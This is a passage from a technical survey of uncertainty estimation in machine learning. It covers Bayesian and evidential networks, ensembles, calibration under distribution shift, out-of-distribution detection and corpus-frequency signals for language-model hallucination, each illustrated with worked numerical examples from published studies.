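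### Bayesian weights and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. The Laplace approximation gives a network such a distribution after training, using a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly worsens the fit.

For two classes, let m be the mean of the gap between the class scores and v its variance over the weights. The averaged confidence is approximately

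1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / √(1 + πv/8)))

so a large variance pulls it towards 50%. Along a ray, m eventually grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t². The ratio in the exponent then settles at a constant. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that this keeps the limit below 100% for two classes, even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution.

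The table continues the example with m = 0.3t.

| t | Softmax | Variance 0.04t² | Variance 0.04t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 87% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 92% | 56% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 92% | 51% |

The limit of 92% arises for the same reason as the ensemble's 60%. Almost every network drawn from the distribution ends at 0% or 100%, and about 93% of them favour the same class, which the formula approximates as 92%. With a variance of t², the limit would be 62%. Developers can lower the limit by choosing a wider prior for the weights, but this also lowers confidence near the training data.

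The last column of the table illustrates a remedy from follow-up work. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU features. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so it eventually outpaces the score gap and the confidence returns to 50%. The return can be slow, and in the example the confidence first rises to about 70%, near t = 5.

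A Gaussian process can also replace a network's final layer. It treats the scores at two inputs as less correlated the farther apart the inputs are in feature space. Suppose the score gap at one training example is 4, the prior variance is 4, and the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2). The mean gap at distance d is then 4 exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 4(1 − exp(−d²)). The formula above gives a confidence of 98% at the example itself, 85% at distance 1, 58% at distance 2 and 51% at distance 3.

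A Gaussian-process output layer can become more uncertain as inputs move away from the training data. Like neighbour distance, this uncertainty estimate fails if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input close to a training example. SNGP and DUE, which both use such output layers, therefore constrain the earlier layers to preserve distances between inputs to some extent.

### Pseudo-counts from evidential and posterior networks

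An evidential network outputs its own pseudo-counts. For each class k, it computes a non-negative number e_k, called the evidence, and applies the smoothing rule for counts:

confidence in k = (e_k + 1) / (sum of all evidence + K)

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced this kind of classifier in 2018. If it outputs evidence of 18 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", its confidence in "positive" is 19/20, or 95%, and its Dirichlet distribution over the class rates is the same as if it had counted 18 positive examples and no negative ones. But the classifier computes the 18 from its learned weights, and the training data may contain no positive example near the input.

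The loss function determines these numbers during training. Write p for the network's confidence in "positive" and S for its total pseudo-count, including the imaginary examples. The Dirichlet distribution then has mean p, and its variance falls as S grows. If the loss is the squared difference between the label y (0 or 1) and a rate drawn from this distribution, its expected value is

(y − p)² + p(1 − p) / (S + 1)

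The second term always falls as S grows, so training pushes S towards infinity whether the data contain ten examples of a kind or ten thousand. A loss that depends only on p would leave S undetermined.

Developers counter this with a penalty on high evidence. With a simple penalty of c × S and p held at 0.9, the best total is S = √(0.09/c) − 1, which is 29 for c = 0.0001 and 299 for c = 0.000001. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula because both the loss and the penalty are averages over examples. The penalties used in practice are more complicated, but developers choose those too.

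*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) summarises several critical analyses of evidential learning, some of which Jürgens and Waegeman co-wrote. According to these analyses, the epistemic uncertainty depends largely on the penalty and is meaningful only in relative terms.

Relative values are enough for many purposes, such as choosing which inputs a person should check, if their order is right. A ReLU network can get the order wrong far from the data. If the evidence is 0.3t for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the confidence rises from 80% at t = 10 to 97% at t = 100, where the evidence is equivalent to 30 examples.

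Laplace's rule also depends on a choice, the number of imaginary examples, but that choice matters less as real examples accumulate. In the calculation above, by contrast, a hundredfold change in c changes S about tenfold regardless of the size of the training set.

Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, tie the evidence more closely to the data. A first network computes features, and a second model estimates the density of each class in that feature space:

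evidence for class k = (number of training examples of class k) × (density of class k at the input's features)

For a class with 5,000 training images and a density of 0.01, the evidence is 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. Using a density answers part of the criticism because a density must integrate to 1, so the network can't assign high evidence everywhere. The evidence also falls to zero where the density does.

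Still, the product is a number of examples per unit of volume in feature space. If that space has six dimensions and training halves all distances in it, the density rises by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, and the evidence from the same 5,000 images rises from 50 to 3,200. An extra constraint can fix the scale of the features, but the loss still determines which inputs lie close together. Ulmer and Cinà mention networks with Dirichlet outputs as a possible solution to the problem they describe.

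### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that distance from the training data is not enough to estimate uncertainty, because it also matters where the data are missing relative to the decision boundary. Their example is a classifier with a single measurement and one boundary. Distant inputs are easy to classify if the training data lie near the boundary, but inputs in the middle are hard if the data lie only at the two extremes, since the data then don't show where the boundary is.

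Their method, VIDS, changes the prior over the weights for each new input. For two classes, let p_i be the probability of "positive" that a given set of weights assigns to training input i, and p* the one it assigns to the new input. The prior is proportional to

p*(1 − p*) × the product of p_i(1 − p_i) over all training inputs

The factor p*(1 − p*) is the probability of one positive and one negative label at the new input. It therefore acts like the two imaginary examples of Laplace's rule, placed at that input. The factor gives weights that predict 50% there about 25 times as much prior probability as weights that predict 99%. Many real labels nearby should outweigh the two imaginary ones.

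The formula also adds an imaginary positive label and an imaginary negative label at every training input, one pair for each real label. If all the real labels at one spot are positive, a flexible model would learn a rate of 2/3 there. Taken literally, the prior would make the model severely underconfident near the data, but Slavutsky and Blei only approximate the result. They train a second network to choose a distribution over the final layer's weights for each input, using small random subsamples of the training data to imitate shifts.

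In one simulation, the single measurement ran from 0 to 1, and the probability of a positive rose steeply around 0.5. The 500 training examples included none between 0.3 and 0.7. VIDS had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of four methods. Its uncertainty was highest in this gap and lowest at the edges, while DUE was more uncertain at the edges, where it had training data. On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in six image tests, but Slavutsky and Blei report no calibration error for them. The shifts in these tests were partial, because about 10% of each training set came from the kind of image that dominated the test set.

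### What each method reports at a very distant input

The table assumes two equally common classes and an input that moves away without limit.

| Method | Report at a very distant input | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of a ReLU network | Confidence near 100% | Slopes of the scores in the last region |
| Deep ensemble | A fixed level from 50% to 100% | Share of members favouring each class |
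| Gaussian weights | A fixed level below 100% | Mean and variance of the weights |
| Gaussian weights with infinite ReLU features | 50% | Variance that grows faster than the squared score |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 50%, if the features are distant too | Distance in feature space |
| Evidential network | Anything from 50% to nearly 100% | Slopes of the evidence outputs |
| Posterior network | 50%, if the estimated density vanishes | Density in feature space |
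| VIDS | Pulled towards 50%, without a guarantee | Imaginary labels and the approximation |
| Ordinary tree or forest | Same confidence as at the edge of the data | Counts in the outermost leaves |
| Mondrian forest | 50% | Distance outside the boxes |
| Neighbour vote | Vote of the nearest examples | Their labels, at any distance |
| Neighbour distance | A distance that grows without limit | Distance in the chosen space |

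Neighbour distance becomes a confidence only once developers fit a mapping.

### What disagreement between models omits

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong within the support of the training data. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble, whose members predict both a value and the amount of noise, on a curve that oscillates rapidly for x below 0.4 and changes slowly above. The labels have almost no noise in the rapid part and a lot in the slow part. Every member smoothed over the rapid oscillations in the same way, and the ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, although the noise was low and the epistemic uncertainty was high.

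For example, suppose the true value is 0.8 without noise, but all five ensemble members predict 0.2. Each member estimates noise from its own squared errors, so its estimated noise variance is 0.36. Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. A count has the same limitation, because its standard error leaves out variation within the cell.

Disagreement also captures only part of the variation between possible models. Retraining on the same data with another random seed gives a different model, and so does training on another sample from the same distribution. The total variance of a prediction is

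average variance across seeds + variance across training sets of the seed-averaged prediction

The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement estimates only the first term. In a simulation, Jiménez and colleagues measured both terms by drawing 20 training sets and training ten networks on each. The disagreement in a ten-member ensemble was lower than the sum of the two terms. So was the epistemic uncertainty from every other method they tried, including ensembles that resample the training data for each member. Similarly, in an experiment by Cavus, redrawing the labels changed the predictions of decision trees far more than expected from the leaf counts.

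Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. They add that distance-based methods don't account for systematic errors either.

### Different tests favour different scores

Researchers test uncertainty scores on several tasks, and no single score is best for all of them. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out the ideal score for each:

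- For separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, it is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. The labels play no part.
- For withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, it is the total expected error, including label noise.
- For finding errors that a better model could avoid, it is the regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor.

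Suppose a familiar patient has symptoms that mean influenza half the time, and the model correctly assigns influenza a probability of 50%. Its error rate is 50%, but its regret, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best predictor's, is zero. For an unusual patient, the model errs 20% of the time and the best predictor would err 5% of the time, so the regret is 15 percentage points. A distance score and a good estimate of regret would both flag the unusual patient. But a doctor who can double-check only one answer should check the familiar patient's, because it is more likely to be wrong.

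Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of labels to estimate the true class probabilities. Ranking the methods by regret gave a largely different order from ranking them by OOD detection or active learning, and some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Smoothed region counts fit this pattern, since in the earlier results they beat softmax scores at detecting unfamiliar images but not at detecting mistakes.

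### Calibration across hospitals, scanners and image types

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They found that temperature scaling becomes less reliable as the test data move away from the data used to fit it.

Roschewitz and colleagues extended such comparisons to realistic shifts, including mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife photographs from new places. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks, combined five training methods with ten methods of recalibrating afterwards, and measured the ECE and Brier score on familiar and shifted images.

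Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever recalibration method they used. Recalibrating each network before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted images, while recalibrating after averaging gave lower error on unshifted ones.

Density-aware calibration, which adjusts softmax confidence by neighbour distance, helped substantially on the mammograms, made some combinations worse on the tissue slides, and changed little on several other tasks, including chest X-rays. Its gains on artificially corrupted photographs therefore didn't carry over reliably to these tasks.

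A simpler change helped single networks more consistently. Roschewitz and colleagues added texture pictures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images they used for recalibration. With about one texture picture for every ten task images, calibration under shift improved for every recalibration method. After accounting for this addition, they found no significant difference between the methods. But the texture pictures often increased calibration error on familiar images, and they harmed ensembles.

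Pretraining made an even larger difference. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those were recalibrated with one of the strongest methods. These results favour ensembles and pretraining over the one distance-based method in the study, but they don't cover Bayesian networks or methods that count examples.

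### When all the scores share poor features

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) tested neighbour distance alongside ten other scores. They took ordinary colour images of stained slides and infrared images with ten wavelength bands from the same prostate tissue, and trained networks to detect tumours. They tested the networks on patients who weren't in the training data, but introduced no other shift.

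Infrared images contain more chemical information, but the infrared networks were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the stained-tissue networks. Their ECE was also higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.11. Of the 11 scores Oh and colleagues tested, six used distances or densities in feature space, and the others used the networks' final scores, gradients or combinations. For each test, they removed the most uncertain images, from 1% to 90% of the total, and compared the ECE of the rest with the ECE after removing images at random. The infrared networks did worse than the stained-tissue networks with all 11 scores.

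The features are probably the cause. When Oh and colleagues reduced each infrared image to its average spectrum and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so the networks had learned almost nothing useful from the shapes in the tissue. The same reduction lowered accuracy on stained images by more than 20 percentage points. If a network doesn't use shape, tissue with an unusual structure but ordinary chemistry will have familiar features. A neighbour search will then find close examples, and the network's own scores will look normal too. Switching from softmax to neighbour distance can't recover information about shape that the features have lost.

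### Wide error bars and the choice of new data

In the materials study described earlier in connection with forests, Dale and colleagues also compared two sources of disagreement between neural networks. The first was an ensemble of five networks with different random seeds. For the second, they varied the weights of a single trained network, kept the variants whose training error stayed below a threshold, fitted a Gaussian to those variants, and drew 500 models from it.

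For compounds with fluorine, which were missing from the training data, the ensemble's error bars were often too short to reach the true formation energy. The error bars from the 500 sampled models were longer and reached it more often, but they were needlessly long for compounds like those in the training data. Their length depended on the threshold, which allowed a training error roughly 30 times that of the original network. Dale and colleagues know of no rule for choosing the threshold.

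Longer error bars didn't make the uncertainty more useful for choosing new training data. For formation energy, adding the fluorine compounds with the most uncertain predictions was no better than adding random ones until the ensemble had received 20% of the available fluorine compounds, or the sampled models about 50%. Iron compounds were a much milder shift, and the ensemble's choices there did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

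Recalibration didn't solve this. One of the two methods multiplied all the uncertainties by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged and so selects almost the same compounds. Dale and colleagues suggest studying uncertainty in the space of input features, but they didn't test neighbour distances or counts.

### A low ECE on very few pixels

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) studied two models for search-and-rescue robots. A segmenter labels the pixels of an image, and a terrain classifier labels small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The test images came from a simulated disaster arena and a physical copy of it.

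| Model | Images | Accuracy | ECE | Pixels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter | Simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 6.0% |
| Segmenter | Real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 1.0% |
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | – |
| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1% | 0.403 | – |

The segmenter's ECE fell by 92%, but it covers only the pixels the segmenter labelled, which are those with scores above a threshold. The segmenter labelled 6% of pixels in the simulated images and 1% in the real ones. The pixels it labelled in the real images were easy cases with confidence near 100%. The low ECE therefore gives no information about the other 99% of the scene, which may contain obstacles.

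Any method that rejects distant or low-count inputs can produce the same effect, because its ECE is calculated only on the inputs it accepts. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting a model's ECE together with the share of the input that it labels.

The terrain classifier's ECE rose by 0.018, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.032 if every patch is treated as independent. But the patches came from only 52 simulated and 72 real images. Resampling whole images widens the interval to −0.022 to 0.059, so the data don't establish that calibration worsened.

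When the models were recalibrated on simulated images, isotonic regression cut the terrain classifier's ECE on real images by 82%, to about 0.07, but temperature scaling made the segmenter's 18 times as large, at about 0.6. A likely reason is that the segmenter was badly overconfident in simulation, so the fitted temperature sharply lowered its confidence, even on real pixels that it labelled correctly.

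## High counts with wrong answers, low counts with right ones

The confidence can be wrong if the relation between input and label changes after training. This can happen even when a cell has enough training examples to make sampling error negligible and the true rate is the same throughout the cell, so that a change in where inputs fall within it does no harm.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

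At the influenza clinic, 990 of 1,000 training patients with a certain set of symptoms had influenza, so Laplace's rule gives a 98.9% probability of influenza. The following winter could go two ways. In world A, 99% of patients with these symptoms still have influenza. In world B, another virus with the same symptoms has largely replaced it, and only 1% do. The training records are identical in both worlds, and so are the new patients' records until someone tests the patients.

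Any program that computes its confidence from these records must give the same result in both worlds, whether it uses counts, neighbour distances or an ensemble. If its confidence in influenza is c, it is off by |c − 0.99| in world A and |c − 0.01| in world B. These errors add up to at least 0.98, so one of them is at least 0.49, even with a million training patients. A confidence of 50% is off by 49 percentage points in both worlds.

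New labels help detect these changes. A single negative influenza test is 99 times as likely in world B as in world A. Smaller changes take more tests to detect. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labelled patients are enough to measure a rate to within five percentage points with 95% probability. A change confined to one cell will only show up in labels from that cell. Information from outside the records, such as news of an outbreak, can also warn developers of a change that the inputs don't reveal.

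### Novel objects among familiar features

Unlike the records in the influenza example, which contain nothing that separates the two worlds, an image often contains the necessary information, but the network discards it. A network that only has to tell cats from airplanes and trucks can do so by detecting fur. A dog also has fur, so its features may be close to those of cats. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network gives clearly different inputs the same or nearly the same features. Neither softmax scores nor distances in feature space can then separate those inputs.

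In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on these three CIFAR-10 classes and then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average relative to their usual spread. The AUROC for separating dogs from familiar images was 0.537, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues conclude that being far away in feature space is a different property from belonging to another distribution, and that no refinement of the distance can make them the same.

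To find out how much information the features had lost, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier, which they called an "oracle", to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors are fitted without the unfamiliar images. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a neighbour method might separate groups that a flat boundary can't, so Li and colleagues' claim that no feature-based method can avoid the error implied by the oracle's AUROC is a little too strong. But neighbour methods also have to work without the unfamiliar examples used to fit the oracle.

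They also tested several remedies:

- **Combining feature distance with softmax scores** helped on some datasets but not consistently. Softmax confidence is also low for familiar images that show several objects, and these were hard to tell from unfamiliar ones (AUROC about 0.6).
- **Adding an "unseen" class** worked only for objects similar to those used to train it. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
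- **Estimating epistemic uncertainty** became less useful as the training set grew. With more familiar data, a Bayesian posterior over the weights narrows, so uncertainty about the weights also shrinks for novel objects. In a test with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, detection fell towards the level of a single fitted network.
- **Larger models** lost less information. But even the largest one tested, which had learned from images across the internet, left the oracle with an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD.

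Even a perfect estimate of the training data's density wouldn't always give the best separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Ranking inputs by the true density of familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs are shifted only upwards.

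But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the second rule's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the density's would still be 0.86. Density can therefore be a sensible compromise when developers don't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### Training that preserves distances

To limit feature collapse, SNGP builds its earlier layers from residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g never increases a distance by more than a factor c, with c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

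(1 − c) × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + c) × distance before

Two different inputs then can't end up with identical features, but the guarantee weakens with every block. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold.

The guarantee also can't cover a whole image network, because the network has to compress its input. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, which a ResNet-50 reduces to 2,048 features. Any continuous function that maps all possible images of that size to 2,048 features must give some different images the same features. Developers can only hope that this rarely happens with images that occur in practice.

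Preserving pixel distances may not be desirable anyway. Moving a photograph of a cat a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than replacing the cat with a dog in the same pose. Li and colleagues point out that developers design image networks to give the same answer after harmless changes such as this shift. A feature space that preserves every difference between images is less useful for classification, and it can make a harmless change look like a novel object.

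### Neighbours that agree on the wrong answer

Wrong labels can produce a confident error even when the feature space keeps all the relevant information. Random labelling mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones. If every example in a cell is truly positive and a careless annotator flips 10% of the labels, the frequency of positives falls to 90% and the majority is still right. But if a laboratory uses the wrong code for one kind of patient, it may mislabel every example in the cell. With 1,000 such examples, Laplace's rule gives the wrong class a probability of 99.9%. Repeated copies of one mislabelled record have the same effect.

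In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained four classifiers, including a neural network and a random forest, to decide whether a short DNA fragment came from an adenovirus, SARS-CoV-2 or the original SARS virus. To lower the quality of the training data, they changed each base in the 5,869 training fragments at random with a fixed probability. They left the 6,000 test fragments unchanged.

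Accuracy declined steadily as the probability of changing each base rose to about 0.75, then dropped sharply. Above that, all four classifiers assigned nearly every fragment to the adenovirus, so they were right only about the third of the fragments that came from it. This is probably because, if a changed base is equally likely to become any of the other three, a probability of 0.75 makes all four bases equally likely, and the fragment no longer contains any information about the original.

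Karr and Ruane measured certainty by changing one position of a test fragment at a time, in all 404 possible ways, and checking how often the classifier gave these neighbours the same answer. For one classifier, which applies Bayes' rule, agreement was high with both clean and badly corrupted data. The four classifiers also agreed with one another in both cases, though they were mostly right with clean data and mostly wrong with badly corrupted data. An ensemble of them would have reported little uncertainty in either case.

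The neural network also failed when Karr and Ruane added good but irrelevant data, about 490 fragments from other organisms, most of them from a mouth bacterium. It stopped assigning any fragment to the adenovirus or the original SARS virus. Yet for all three classifiers in this test, almost every fragment had the same answer as all of its neighbours, which Karr and Ruane call "a false sense of security". The exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, because the classifiers were simple, with a single hidden unit in each layer of the neural network, and Karr and Ruane repeated only their first experiment. Their neighbours are altered test fragments with predicted labels, whereas a neighbour vote uses the recorded labels of training examples. Both kinds of agreement can be high when the training data are misleading.

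A shortcut feature misleads even when every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 training X-rays have a ward's marker in the corner, and 980 of them show pneumonia because the ward admits the sickest patients. A network may learn to rely on the marker instead of the lungs. If another hospital puts the same marker on every X-ray, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia, a healthy patient's image will still have very close nearest neighbours, 98% of which show pneumonia.

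For the complete images, this is covariate shift, because healthy lungs with a marker have become common but still look healthy. In the network's feature space, it is a label-rule change, because the pneumonia rate among images with the marker has fallen from 98% to 10%. The two-worlds argument therefore applies to any score computed from these features, although a doctor could see the difference in the image.

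Shin and Kim designed their neighbour score to catch confident errors by looking for details that don't fit the predicted class. The program works as follows:

1. It finds the 512 directions in feature space along which correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. The largest differences between classes lie mainly in these directions, and the softmax has already used them.
2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to the 100th nearest of these training images in the predicted class.
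3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into ranks from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for more typical images.
4. It computes w × ln(softmax rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank), with w chosen on validation images.

With w = 0.9, an image with a softmax rank of 0.6 and a distance rank of 0.01 gets a score of −0.92. An image with an average distance rank of 0.5 would get the same score if its softmax rank were only 0.39. Being very unusual therefore lowers an image's score as much as reducing its softmax rank by about a third.

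The table shows how well three scores separate right from wrong answers, as an average AUROC over 77 sets of shifted images.

| Network | Softmax | Distance to all training images | Shin and Kim's combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

On Shin and Kim's main measure of ranking, the combination did at least as well as the softmax in 382 of 385 tests across five networks. The improvements were small, however, and the softmax had a weight of 0.70 to 0.95 in the combination, so the combination could hardly do much worse than the softmax alone. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class in every direction. The X-ray with the misleading marker may be such a case if the network's other features don't respond to healthy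 lungs.

### Right answers far from the data

The middle column of the table also has evidence of the opposite problem. ViT-B/16's AUROC of 0.49 means its right answers were about as far from the training images as its wrong ones, so refusing distant inputs would have removed both at about the same rate.

Irrelevant features can leave an input far from its training neighbours even when the network answers correctly. Suppose a new camera changes each of 400 features by 0.1, and the network doesn't use any of them to choose its answer. Every image moves by 0.1 × √400, or 2 units. If familiar images usually lie within 1 unit of their neighbours, a distance threshold could reject all the new images, even though the network's answers haven't changed.

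Li and colleagues measured how much such features matter for detecting novel classes. When they kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. Developers therefore can't tell which features to ignore unless they know what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

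A model can also be right far from the data because it has learned a rule that continues to hold. A program trained on the numbers 0 to 999 can learn that a number is even if its last digit is even. This rule correctly classifies 48,302,716, while a method that returns to 50% far from the data would treat that number as undecided. But the training numbers fit the rule "even if the last digit is even and the number is below 10,000" equally well. High confidence in the simpler rule comes from an assumption about which rules are plausible, and a count of nearby examples doesn't include that assumption.

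The cost of refusing such inputs depends on how harmful errors are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays if the chance of being right exceeds t. The table applies this rule to 2,000 inputs far from the training data. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

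| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Score if 90% of answers are right | Score if 50% are right | Score for refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1,200 | −2,000 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | −8,000 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −2,000 | −18,000 | 0 |

If the model is right 90% of the time, refusing all 2,000 inputs loses 1,800 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The count is equally low whether accuracy is 90% or 50%, so developers need labelled examples from outside the usual range to measure the accuracy.

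Training a network to be cautious can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues used outlier exposure to make a CIFAR-10 network uncertain about images from other classes. The network became better at detecting most kinds of novel object, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which it should still have recognised.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

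For a language model, the training data are a corpus, often trillions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Developers can't list the neighbours of every question, but they can index the corpus and count how often a phrase occurs within milliseconds. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use such counts to decide when a model should look something up:

1. Before the model answers, the program counts how often the names in the question appear in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents from Wikipedia.
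2. After each sentence, it extracts the claims as pairs of names and a relation, such as a film, "directed by" and a person.
3. If the two names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, it retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again.

Min and colleagues tested this on questions that require linking several facts, using a 7-billion-parameter model and its 4-trillion-token training corpus. The table groups 1,000 of the questions by how often the names in them appear in that corpus.

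| Average count of the names | Questions | Right without retrieval | Right with QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 416 | 12% | 25% |
| 51 to 500 | 264 | 24% | 33% |
| 501 to 5,000 | 212 | 26% | 41% |
| Above 5,000 | 108 | 26% | 43% |

Without retrieval, accuracy doubled between the first row and the second and then hardly changed. A high count for the names is weak evidence that the model knows how they are connected, and even in the last row the model was wrong 74% of the time. The counts were still useful for deciding when to retrieve, with an overall accuracy of 33%, compared with 25% for the best competing method, which used the model's internal signals. GPT-5-chat, whose training data are not public, scored 60% with the same corpus and 51% with the best alternative. The counts and the retrieved documents together produced these gains, but they don't provide a calibrated confidence.

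Simple phrase counts are weaker predictors of whether an answer is right. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted runs of one to five tokens in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. In two tests that gave the model no supporting text, counts for the question separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's own token probabilities did better. Adding counts to those probabilities raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77% to 78% on TriviaQA and from 59% to 73% on NQ-Open. Guessing would give 50%. The larger gain is uncertain, because a single threshold on the probabilities already reached 64% on NQ-Open and results varied by 6 to 13 percentage points between runs.

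Kalai and colleagues connect counts to errors through facts that appear only once. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from a pattern. A model may well reproduce a birthday after a single mention, but the number of single mentions also indicates how many birthdays are missing altogether, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further statements would concern people not mentioned at all.

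For N training examples of such facts, the bound for birthdays holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own statements and the share of training statements that the model considers more likely than 1/364. If 20% of the facts appear once and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but then δ is large. The bound therefore applies to models straight after their initial training on text, and Kalai and colleagues stress that later training can make a model decline to answer.

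*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the relation with controlled simulations, in which the rate of invented facts rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of invention, as the δ term allows. The bound reveals little about facts that people repeat often. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the bound, notes that titles of published articles rarely appear only once, so rarity does not explain why models invent references.

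### Repeated errors, paraphrases and unwritten inferences

A corpus count measures how often people wrote something, which may differ from how often it is true. If 900 documents repeat a misconception and 100 correct it, confidence based on plain frequency is 90% for the misconception. QuCo-RAG's check would also accept it, because the names involved often occur together. According to Kalai and colleagues, language models reproduce errors from their training data, though later training reduces some common misconceptions.

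*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to classify a statement as false when its estimated frequency was higher. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, and the frequencies were elicited estimates, not corpus counts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers the explanation that frequent patterns act as shortcuts that lead a model away from the correct reasoning.

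Equal counts don't always lead to equal confidence. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The models tended to prefer the correct answer, although matching frequencies alone would favour neither. The preference disappeared when the wrong answers followed a coherent false rule. This is probably because a consistent rule, true or false, is easier for a model to learn than a collection of unrelated mistakes. If so, a systematic misconception is more dangerous than random errors that appear equally often.

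A change in a fact after training is a label-rule change in text. If a company replaced its director last month, the corpus may link the company to the previous director thousands of times. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed corpus has no useful statistics about later events. The program correctly retrieves documents for a newly founded company, because the count is zero, but it accepts the outdated answer about the replaced director because that count is high.

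Even in an accurate and current corpus, two names can occur together without having the relation a model states. Min and colleagues examined sentences with false claims from two sets of incorrectly answered questions. The check for names that never occur together caught 47% of these sentences in one set and 52% in the other. Of the sentences it missed, 59% and 68% stated a wrong relation between names that do occur together, such as calling a film's actor its director.

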